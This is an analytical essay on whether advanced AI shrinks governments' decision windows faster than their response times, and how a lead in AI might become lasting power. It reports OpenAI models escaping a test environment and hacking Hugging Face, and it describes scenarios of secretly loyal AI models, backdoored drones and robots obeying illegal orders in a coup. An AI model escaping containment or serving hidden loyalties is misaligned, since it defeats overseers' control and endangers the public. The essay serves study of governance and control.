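# Advanced AI, government response time and the balance of power between states, companies and attackers

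## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Governments take time to respond to threats. Someone has to notice the threat and tell the people with the power to act, who then have to choose a response and carry it out. Advanced AI may change both how long this takes and how long a government has before the harm becomes hard to undo. The claim is that AI will shorten the time available by more than it shortens the time needed, and that power will therefore shift from public bodies to the companies that build AI, to attackers who use it, or to a few officials who can act without waiting for anyone else.

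Suppose a company finishes training a model that can break into a water utility's control system without human help, or a criminal group already has such a model and is using it to attack. The company has its test results and the criminals know their own plans, so either can act before the ministry in charge of water supply, which learns of the matter only when somebody tells it or when the pumps stop. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make a related point about research inside AI companies in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The companies use the relevant systems internally first, and a great deal could happen there before anyone outside sees it.

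Nearly every version of the claim involves three parties. A public authority is a body with legal power to act on the public's behalf, such as a ministry, regulator, court, parliament or army. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable AI models. A hostile actor is a criminal group, foreign state or insider that uses AI against a public authority or the public. These categories can overlap. A hostile foreign intelligence service is also a public authority in its own country, and an employee who steals a model becomes a hostile actor while still employed by the developer.

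### Time needed and time available

The decision window is the time available before an event does harm that is hard to undo. Response time is the time an institution takes from the start of the event to effective action. AI can shorten either one, and the two are easy to confuse. An attacker who uses AI to write intrusion code in an hour instead of a week shortens the decision window. A health ministry can shorten its response time by using AI to read laboratory reports as they come in.

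How the two effects compare depends on the threat. Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence could speed up together in cyber security. They are less hopeful about disease, because AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture the vaccine and give it to people one at a time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses "asymmetric acceleration" for the general worry that technology speeds up while people and institutional schedules do not.

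The comparison gives a simple test. An authority keeps up with a threat when

*detection + notice + decision + execution < decision window.*

Detection runs from the start of the event until anyone records it. Notice runs from then until the report reaches an authority with the power to act. Decision ends when that authority settles what to do, and execution ends when the action takes effect. Both sides of the inequality are measured from the start of the event, so the time left in the window shrinks even before anyone notices an attack.

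Older fields have used versions of this test for decades. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972), a paper on whether governments should try to steer the economy, quotes the economist Milton Friedman on three lags: between the need for action and its recognition, between recognition and action, and between the action and its effects. Because of the last lag, execution time has to run until the action takes effect. An order to disconnect a network, for example, changes nothing until an engineer disconnects it. Fire engineers compare the time people need to escape a building with the time until the fire overcomes them. In *ASET And RSET*, Purser (2003) warns that engineers focus mostly on the time people take to walk to the exit, although the time before they start to move is often longer.

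In computer security, the same idea goes back to the writer Winn Schwartau. His formula, P > D + R, means that a barrier must hold for longer than it takes to detect an attack and react to it. His example is a jewellery shop. If the window is ordinary glass that offers no protection, and the alarm and the police together take 121 seconds, the robbers have 121 seconds. A shopkeeper who cannot make the police arrive sooner can still fit stronger glass. Likewise, governments can benefit as much from lengthening the time they have to respond as from responding faster.

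An invented example shows why each stage should be timed separately. An intruder gets into a water utility and needs 12 days to reach the controls and destroy the backups. The utility's staff take 14 days to spot the intrusion and one day to report it. The regulator then takes two days to decide and one to act. The regulator buys an AI system that halves its decision time.

| Case (all figures in days) | Detection | Notice | Decision | Execution | Response time | Decision window | Result |
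|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 14 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 18 | 12 | 6 late |
| Decision takes half as long | 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 12 | 5 late |
| Detection takes half as long instead | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 1 to spare |
| Detection takes half as long, and the intruder also uses AI | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 4 | 7 late |

With the purchase, the regulator arrives five days late instead of six, which makes no difference to the utility's customers because the backups are gone either way. Spending the money on detection would have saved the backups. In the last row, the authority is further behind than at the start, even though its response is a week faster.

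Whether authorities will fail also depends on how much slack they had to begin with, so evidence that windows are shrinking faster than response times is not enough to settle the question. An authority that needs five days and has 20 can lose two thirds of its window and still be in time, even if it responds no faster. One that needed 18 days and had 12 was failing before AI had any effect.

Public health agencies already time the stages of their response against the 7-1-7 target: seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete early response actions. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, applied it to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Which stage was slow depended on the type of disease. Outbreaks spread by insects and other vectors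 took a median of 38 days to detect and four to respond to, while foodborne and waterborne outbreaks took one day to detect and 17 to respond to. Each median rests on only five events, and officials chose the events for their relevance to planning, not at random. The method also works on a national scale, and Thailand's health ministry has used it to time 1,435 events, as Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026) report in *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*.

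A delay in one stage of a response can cancel all the time saved in the others. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) describes the co-pilot who hijacked an Ethiopian Airlines flight in February 2014. He told ground control himself, so detection and notice took almost no time. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss escort because the Swiss Air Force did not fly before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

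The notice stage of an AI incident often depends on private companies. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI providers tell a government agency about an incident within 24 hours of discovering it, after which the agency would coordinate any containment. The 24 hours start at discovery, so the rule would not speed up detection, and a provider may also need time to work out whether an event counts as an incident. For the decision stage, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* says there are no clear thresholds for when an AI system's escape from human control should trigger an emergency response. One way to shorten this stage is a trigger rule, a response that an authority settles in advance and that takes effect when a stated event or measurement occurs. Differential access,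 giving defenders or public bodies a capability earlier or more fully than others, is meant mostly to speed up detection and execution.

The test suits a single attack better than a slow policy question. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how long governments will be able to restrain AI development if they want to. That window could close gradually, as chips spread to places that nobody tracks or as training a given model takes less computing power, and Barnett argues that it may be impossible to know when the point of no return arrives. Barnett considers the political influence of AI companies reversible, but the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. On this view, a government can recover from being late to curb lobbying, but probably not from being late to stop such a release.

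### Who could end up with more power

If public authorities keep failing the test, it seems to follow that the state loses power. A developer or an attacker that acts while a ministry is still reading the briefing gets its way by default. This is usually called strategic advantage, a lead in capability, information or speed that lets one actor get its way against another's resistance.

But an authority can also pass the test by leaving out the people who might object, which is the quickest way to shorten the decision stage. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) points out that states in crises have historically expanded their power through emergency measures that bypass normal democratic checks. A minister who skips parliament and the courts may easily act in time, and the four-stage test would count this as a success because it measures only whether the authority was in time, not whether anyone could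 have stopped it. The possible outcomes should therefore include "a few officials gain power" as well as "the state loses power".

The two can happen at once, since a state is made up of many bodies. A head of government might gain power over the legislature while losing it to the company that supplies the government's AI. Remedies can also shift power between companies and government officials. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that more government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

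Power concentration is a state in which a few people can make major decisions without effective checks, while a power grab is an event in which someone seizes control of an institution by illegitimate means. Power can become concentrated without a grab, for example through wealth or through laws that a parliament passes legitimately but in a hurry. A grab may also fail, or succeed in one institution and leave the others intact.

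### Three links

The claim is really three claims in a row:

1. AI capability grows faster than institutions adapt.
2. The resulting gap gives someone an advantage over others.
3. The advantage lasts, and it escapes the checks that would normally bring it back under control.

The gap between a technology and the rules and bodies meant to govern it is called the pacing problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this problem in AI, where the best systems improve significantly from month to month while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. One common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may need only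 minutes for such a task, since the time horizon measures task difficulty rather than the model's speed. A longer time horizon therefore does not directly measure how much the decision window has shortened.

The extreme case would be an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised period of very fast AI progress that begins when AI systems do most AI research. Chan and colleagues describe it as years of advances compressed into months or less. The three-link claim does not depend on an intelligence explosion, since a gap could open at an ordinary pace of progress, but an explosion would widen the gap and leave less time to close it.

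Each link can fail while the ones before it hold. Capability may advance faster than the law without giving anybody an advantage, because several rival developers have it or because defenders got it as early as attackers did. A real advantage may still disappear when competitors catch up, a court issues an injunction or voters remove a government. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it has to explain why the available mechanisms of correction fail. Someone who gives each link a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the full chain about 34%.

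### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory, including economic models of AI research, can show how a gap might open and under what conditions a lead would reinforce itself, but not that those conditions hold. Trials can test one part of the first link, whether officials work faster with AI tools, and simulations provide some evidence of how officials choose under pressure. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each of which put fifteen to twenty senior officials in the role of Cabinet members. Such exercises test judgement well but are a poor guide to response time, because the organisers give the players the news, which leaves out the time that detection and notice would take.

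Measurements of cyber attack and defence come closest to quantifying both sides of the inequality, but only for one kind of threat. Incident records capture the delays of real institutions, but they omit undiscovered and undisclosed incidents and often lack the most important dates. Farhang and Grossklags examined 1,795 hacking and malware incidents in a public database that ran to 2016. They found an exact time to discovery for 150 incidents and an exact time to data theft for five.

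Disputes between governments and AI companies are relevant to the later links because one side's advantage meets resistance, and observers can see which side gave way. But there have been few such disputes, and each has its own politics. It is hardest to observe whether an advantage lasts, since a recent dispute is weak evidence about who will hold power in ten years. The argument that it lasts has to rely on theory and older history.

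## Theory: why AI progress could outrun government decisions

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, makes the most detailed argument that AI will leave governments too little time. They think the supply of skilled researchers has largely set the speed of technological progress. AI could increase that supply very quickly. Technology would then change faster than it ever has, but people would make the resulting decisions at roughly the same speed as now.

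### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI's contribution to research by the number of human researchers who could contribute as much. Each year, developers train the largest models with about 4.5 times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance to about a third. Together, these give more than a tenfold gain a year. Developers could use the whole gain to run equally capable models with less computing power. The computing power available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold each year, so the number of copies could grow 25-fold annually. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The argument depends on the ratio between these growth rates, 2,400% to 4%, which is 600.

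Growth at that rate is easy to overlook at first. Suppose AI systems do one thousandth as much research as people do, and both keep growing at these rates. After one year, total research effort is up by about 6%, and people account for most of the rise. After two years it is up by about 70%, and after three it is nearly 17 times its starting level. The starting figure is invented, but the example shows why parity, the point at which AI systems together contribute as much research as people do, matters so much. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades and possible well within one.

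More research does not produce proportionally more technology. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and they tend to make the easy discoveries first. Economists express both effects in a formula, where *g* is the growth rate of technology, *S* is research effort, *A* is the level technology has already reached and *α* is a constant:

*g = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4*

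For technology to advance ten times as fast from the first day, research effort has to jump about 21-fold, because 21.5 to the power of 0.75 is 10. It then has to grow by 40% a year to make up for discoveries getting harder, reaching about 620 times its original level by the end of the decade. Research effort grows far more than that even in the cautious scenario in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where the largest training runs have stopped growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement. In that scenario, effort still grows fivefold a year after parity, or about ten million-fold over ten years, which the formula converts into more than 300 years of progress at the present rate.

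But research also needs experiments, and some of these can't be rushed. More AI systems wouldn't make the patients in a drug trial respond sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress could still be ten times faster on average if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation moved fast enough. They also expect abundant AI labour to design much better experiments. In a footnote, they try a less favourable formula, in which extra researchers become almost useless because the remaining work has to wait for experiments. The ten-million-fold increase then gives growth of 19.6% a year, which is above the 15% or so needed for a tenfold speed-up. But they concede that the case "no longer seems clear", especially if discoveries also get harder.

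### Faster technology, same people

Faster AI progress would put governments at a disadvantage only if their decisions did not speed up as much. The argument is that they would not, because people still have to sleep, read and talk to each other, and institutions still have their schedules. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time.

To illustrate this, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The first test of an atomic bomb then comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. The effect would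 be the same if technology advanced at its historical speed but everyone were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

The example speeds up the crisis along with the technology, but it is not obvious that faster technology would mean a faster crisis. Soviet leaders would still have needed sleep, and ships carrying missiles to Cuba would not have sailed ten times faster because research was moving ten times faster. Faster research would certainly bring new problems more often. A ministry that needs three months to deal with each new technology can handle four a year. If 40 arrive in a year, it falls behind by 36, even if none of them is more urgent than before. The time available to respond to a single event shrinks only where the event itself speeds up, as when software carries out an attack.

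One institutional schedule is the notice period for meetings at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. The FDA held a key meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies had announced their final trial results. One possible reason, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, is that the FDA must announce such meetings at least 15 calendar days ahead. The notice period can account for only about half of the delay, but more happens during a fixed period as technological change speeds up. At ten times today's pace, 15 days would bring as much change as 150 days do now. A government can change a notice period, unlike the need for sleep, but the public would then have less time to prepare for the meeting.

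AI developers also make this argument. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. He writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to "the full country of geniuses", meaning a data centre full of AI systems with outstanding abilities. He worries that even the recent policy response is "at least a year out of step". Anthropic was promoting its own legislative proposal alongside the essay, so he is not a neutral source.

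Amodei also explains why governments could not simply have legislated sooner. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what the dangers would be, and a law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the most important risks. Anthropic had this problem with its voluntary safety rules. He writes that if the company fixed its requirements in advance, those that turned out to matter very little could easily take up 95% of the compliance effort. In medicine, where regulation already exists, he expects AI to produce so many new drugs that the approval system, which typically takes seven to eight years per drug, will hold back the benefits.

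### The pacing problem before AI

Complaints that the law cannot keep up with technology are much older than AI. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, finds them in writing on railways, computers, in vitro fertilisation and the internet. Two legal treatises on the railway industry's problems had appeared by 1858. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) calls the law's lag "the pacing problem" in its subtitle.

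*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) makes the stronger claim that technology is accelerating while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down, because legislatures are gridlocked and regulation has become rigid. Some problems then fall under outdated rules and others under none. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) connects this gap with the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. A parliament that acted sooner would not escape this dilemma, because it would know less about those effects.

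Bennett Moses is wary of describing law and technology as being in a race, which implies that each has a measurable position. Her earlier article *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* points out that people who say the law must "keep up" seldom define what they mean, and that most new technology needs no new law. Murder is a crime whatever device the killer uses. Similarly, breaking into a hospital's computers is the same offence whether the criminal uses an AI model or does it by hand.

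Bennett Moses sorts the legal problems that new technology can cause into four kinds. The technology may need a special law, it may be unclear how existing rules apply, the rules may cover too much or too little, or they may rest on a premise that is no longer true. Faster lawmaking would not solve all of these problems for AI. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, it was unclear whether the European Union could enforce its AI Act in this case, because the act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. The act may cover too little, but its drafters chose this exemption, so a faster legislature could have written the same one.

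### How many doublings fit into one law

The AI Act's public dates help quantify the pacing problem. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, about a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models to a text designed around uses such as facial recognition. The act entered into force in August 2024, 40 months after the proposal. The EU has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

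The usual measure of the speed of AI progress is the 50% time horizon. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and much faster since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, used a stricter version that requires 80% success and put the recent doubling time at about four months. Dividing the length of a legislative process by the doubling time gives the number of doublings that happen during the process.

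| Legislative process | Months | Doublings at 7 months each | Growth in time horizon | Doublings at 4 months each | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 40 | 5.7 | about 50-fold | 10 | about 1,000-fold |
| AI Act, from proposal to the first postponed high-risk duties | 80 | 11.4 | about 2,800-fold | 20 | about 1 million-fold |
| The postponement, from proposal to entry into force | 8 | 1.1 | about 2-fold | 2 | 4-fold |

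At the slower rate, if a model could do one-hour tasks when the Commission made its proposal, its successor could do 50-hour tasks when the law entered into force. At the faster rate, the successor could do 1,000-hour tasks, equivalent to about half a year of full-time work.

The last row of the table shows that the EU can change its AI law in eight months when enough of its members want the change, although amending a few provisions is easier than writing a whole law. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* predicted that the AI Act would be difficult to amend, but the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and it was law by the end of July 2026. The amendment also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

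Disagreement has also delayed legislation in the United States. Two members of the House of Representatives quickly drafted a bill on safety testing in April 2026, after Anthropic warned about its model Mythos. According to the Indian Express, some members wanted to wait until after the November elections, others did not want to restrict an industry that President Trump wanted to keep free of regulation, and companies lobbied heavily. Five months later, there was still no vote in sight. Most of the delay came from disagreement about whether to act at all, which a faster procedure would not have removed.

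The growth figures in the table are illustrative because neither rate describes the period from 2021 to 2024, and the four-month rate comes from more recent models. METR's January table lists a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a 61-fold increase in 29 months, or a doubling about every five months. These figures predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%.

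METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A line of models that starts at one hour reaches that limit after four doublings, which take 28 months at the slower rate and 16 months at the faster one. At either rate, METR's current tasks would stop giving reliable measurements before a law on the AI Act's timetable entered into force.

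Doubling an AI system's time horizon does not necessarily double its power. A system that can work on an intrusion for two days instead of one may get no further if the defenders have closed the only way in, or it may go from complete failure to complete success if the intrusion takes a day and a half. A doubling also does not always make a law outdated. The AI Act lets regulators demand information, order fixes and block a model across Europe, regardless of how long a task the model can do. A shortage of staff may limit the use of most of these powers more than the wording of the law does. The Commission's AI safety unit had only about 40 people in September 2026.

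### Invention and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that better models will not quickly change the world. They say that a new method must first be built into useful products, which people and organisations are then slow to adopt. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. If AI spreads in the same way, its largest effects will also take decades, and governments will have time to adjust.

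There is good evidence that adoption is slow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years. Opposition can also slow the technology itself. Local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

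This objection works well for slow changes such as those in the labour market, but less well for emergencies. An attacker can cause harm with a new model before the rest of the economy adopts it, and so can a developer whose model escapes during a test, as in the Hugging Face case. Slow adoption could even make matters worse, because ministries, hospitals and water utilities also take years to change how they work. If they adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the quickest attackers may be using it before they can defend themselves with it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that criminal groups also have to learn and reorganise, so the outcome depends on how quickly each side adopts new tools.

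### Whether AI progress can sustain itself

The fastest scenarios depend on AI speeding up its own development. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort finds better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop could keep accelerating progress even if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same. They multiply the strengths of its three links:

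*return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1*

If the product is above one, progress keeps speeding up. If it is below one, the loop alone produces ever slower growth.

The return to research is estimated at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The effect of better algorithms on capability is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. The effect of capability on research productivity therefore has to exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

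To see how close AI is to this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% per point, below the required 15%, which would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. For example, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for its own coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

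The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. One estimate listed by Cunningham and colleagues puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, the return to research then roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. However, technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain would come to about 4% per point, which is too little on either estimate of algorithmic progress.

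Overall AI progress offers a rough check on whether the loop has already taken hold. If it has, the best score on the index should be rising at an increasing rate. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In September 2026, Epoch AI put growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The pace therefore nearly doubled once, around 2024, and has stayed roughly steady since. This suggests that the loop has not taken hold, although a recent change might not show up yet.

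The wider argument could hold even without a self-sustaining loop, since the cautious scenario of MacAskill and Moorhouse already assumes there is none. If a loop does occur, it may speed up only some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid gains are more likely in tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than in messier ones. Finding a flaw in a program is closer to the first kind of task, while persuading a thousand utilities to install the repair is the second kind. Faster progress on checkable tasks alone could therefore leave cyber defenders with less time, even if it did little for the economy.

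Forecasts of AI progress vary widely. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert forecast for artificial general intelligence is 2050, provided it arrives this century. These forecasts concern different questions, so they do not directly contradict each other. But a government would need emergency procedures now if it planned for 2028, whereas it could pass and revise several ordinary laws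 first if it planned for 2050.

### Measured, extrapolated and assumed

The dates of laws are recorded. The growth of computing power is also measured, but figures such as 4.5-fold a year are less precise than they look. For 2022 to 2024, the 90% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. Time horizons are measured up to about 16 hours, on METR's set of tasks.

Parity between AI and human research is an extrapolation from these trends. The prediction of a century of progress in a decade extrapolates further, using a formula that economists fitted to a period when research effort grew by about 4% a year. Nobody has observed what happens when research effort grows fivefold. The four-month doubling time is measured over a short recent period, and applying it to the 40 months that a law takes assumes that the pace will continue.

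The theory's least supported premise is that human decisions will stay about as slow as they are now. MacAskill and Moorhouse support it with Robert Kennedy's recollection, one agency's notice period and the general observation that people are hard to speed up. They acknowledge that AI advisers might help significantly but don't estimate by how much. The theory therefore predicts how fast AI will progress without a comparable estimate for human decisions.

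## Theory: how a lead in AI could become lasting power

If AI progress outruns government decisions, the people with the best AI can act before anyone stops them. Most such advantages fade as rivals catch up and institutions respond, so anyone who expects a lasting shift of power has to explain why this one would last. One explanation is that a lead in AI might keep growing until nobody can close it. Another is that a short lead might be enough, because its holder could use it to seize something others cannot take back, such as control of an army.

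*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief that a lead in AI would keep growing the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters think somebody could develop superintelligence, AI better than the best humans at everything, within a few years. By then AI would do most AI research, so the leader's progress would speed up and even a small lead would become impossible to close. The leader's AI would also design new weapons, such as missile defences good enough to cancel out a rival's nuclear deterrent. The leader would then have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically.

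Anthropic has used the idea to attract investors. In a pitch deck that Amadori and colleagues quote, it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop the other explanation in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy.

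### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose two developers improve at the same rate, and each doubles the capability of its AI every *d* months. The follower reaches every level *L* months after the leader. In those *L* months the leader's capability doubles *L/d* times, so

*leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(L/d)*

| Length of the lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
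|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 4 months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 128 times |

When progress is faster, the same lead in time gives a larger advantage in capability. But if both developers keep improving at the same exponential rate, however fast, a leader that is 1.7 times as capable today will still be 1.7 times as capable in ten years. The argument that a lead becomes lasting power therefore depends on a growth rate that rises over time, or on a level of capability at which something important suddenly becomes possible.

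A single acceleration in AI progress widens the leader's relative lead only until the follower accelerates too. Suppose two developers each double their AI's capability every four months until it can do all their research, and every month after that. The leader reaches that point three months before the follower, when its AI is 1.7 times as capable as the follower's. By the time the follower reaches it, the leader's AI has doubled three more times and is eight times as capable. The ratio then stays at eight because both double every month.

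The ratio keeps rising only if each doubling takes less time than the last. If doublings take four months, then two, then one, then half a month, a three-month lead produces a ratio of 1.7 after four months, 4 after seven months and 6.7 two weeks later. But growth can't accelerate for ever, and if the leader reaches a limit first, the follower catches up.

Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over all AI research, better software alone brings as much progress as three years do at recent rates. A follower four months behind would then be behind by three years of such progress, about the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. With a doubling time of four months, three years is nine doublings, so the leader would be about 500 times as capable as the follower instead of twice as capable. Davidson's estimate leaves a 60% chance of a smaller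 effect, and measurements so far do not suggest that AI research has begun to accelerate in this way.

A capability threshold can matter even without any acceleration. Suppose that breaking into a country's military networks takes a certain level of capability, and one developer reaches it in March and another in June. The first is only 1.7 times as capable as the second, but for three months only the first can get in. Its monopoly then ends, unless it has used that time to gain a lasting advantage. To prevent a lasting shift in power, a public authority has to find out about the capability and act on it within those three months, so an authority that needs a year would be too late.

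The formula also treats capability as a single number, although a developer may lead in programming while trailing in weapons design.

### How far behind the followers are

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is a rough measure of how long a lead lasts. Once an open-weight model reaches a given level of capability, nobody has exclusive use of that capability. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its capability index. Its earlier measurement put the lag at three months and seven points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. If capability doubles every four months, a four-month lag makes the leader twice as capable.

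The true lead may be longer. Epoch AI found that frontier scores rise by about 14 points a year, so eight points would be nearly seven months of progress. The two figures may differ because the lag in months is counted from when a closed model first reached the same level, and the best closed model has since improved. For example, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined measure, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). The best closed model already scored 60.

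The lag also depends on the test. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests show. Poor hosting by the outside companies that run open models for private testers may explain some of that difference, since it can lower a model's score.

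All these figures compare released models, but developers use their own models before releasing them. Forethought notes that Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. Adding a three-month delay to a four-month lag gives a lead of seven months, or a factor of 3.4 if the doubling time is four months. A developer that withheld its best model altogether would also be harder to imitate, because competitors could not train their own models on its output, which is one way to catch up and is known as distillation.

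Even so, rivals could well overcome a lead of four to eight months, and the lead has changed little since 2025. The forecast in Anthropic's pitch deck has not come true yet, although the "subsequent cycles" have only just begun. If attackers get a dangerous capability about four months after its developer releases it, defenders have about four months to prepare. That is little time for public authorities, given that the EU needed eight months just to postpone parts of its AI Act.

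### Replacing the people who could refuse

A coup does not need a lasting lead in AI, because its leaders can afterwards rely on the institutions they have captured. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought start from the fact that even dictators depend on other people to carry guns, collect taxes and run power stations, and that these people can refuse. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The Forethought researchers consider AI that outperforms top human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. A leader with such AI might not need anyone's consent.

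The most direct danger is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. In one scenario, tension rises between two powers, and an army hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers. The manufacturer trains the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so some of the robots will carry out illegal orders. Haste and a badly written specification are enough to make a coup possible later, even if no one planned it in advance.

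AI could also have a hidden loyalty, like a spy. Suppose the head of an AI company replaces most of its researchers with AI systems that do what he tells them. He orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models make the following generation loyal to him too. Years later, the army buys drones that run on one of these models. The drones pass every safety test, but they obey him when he needs them.

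This would be very hard now. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but the deception is basic and easy to discover, and the technical work would be difficult to hide from colleagues. Forethought expects both obstacles to weaken as AI takes over research, because there would be fewer colleagues to notice. Detection may improve too. Auditors could test a model in a huge range of situations, study its inner workings or search its training data for signs of tampering. Their success would depend largely on whether they have AI about as good as the company's own, and on how much of the model and its data the company lets them see.

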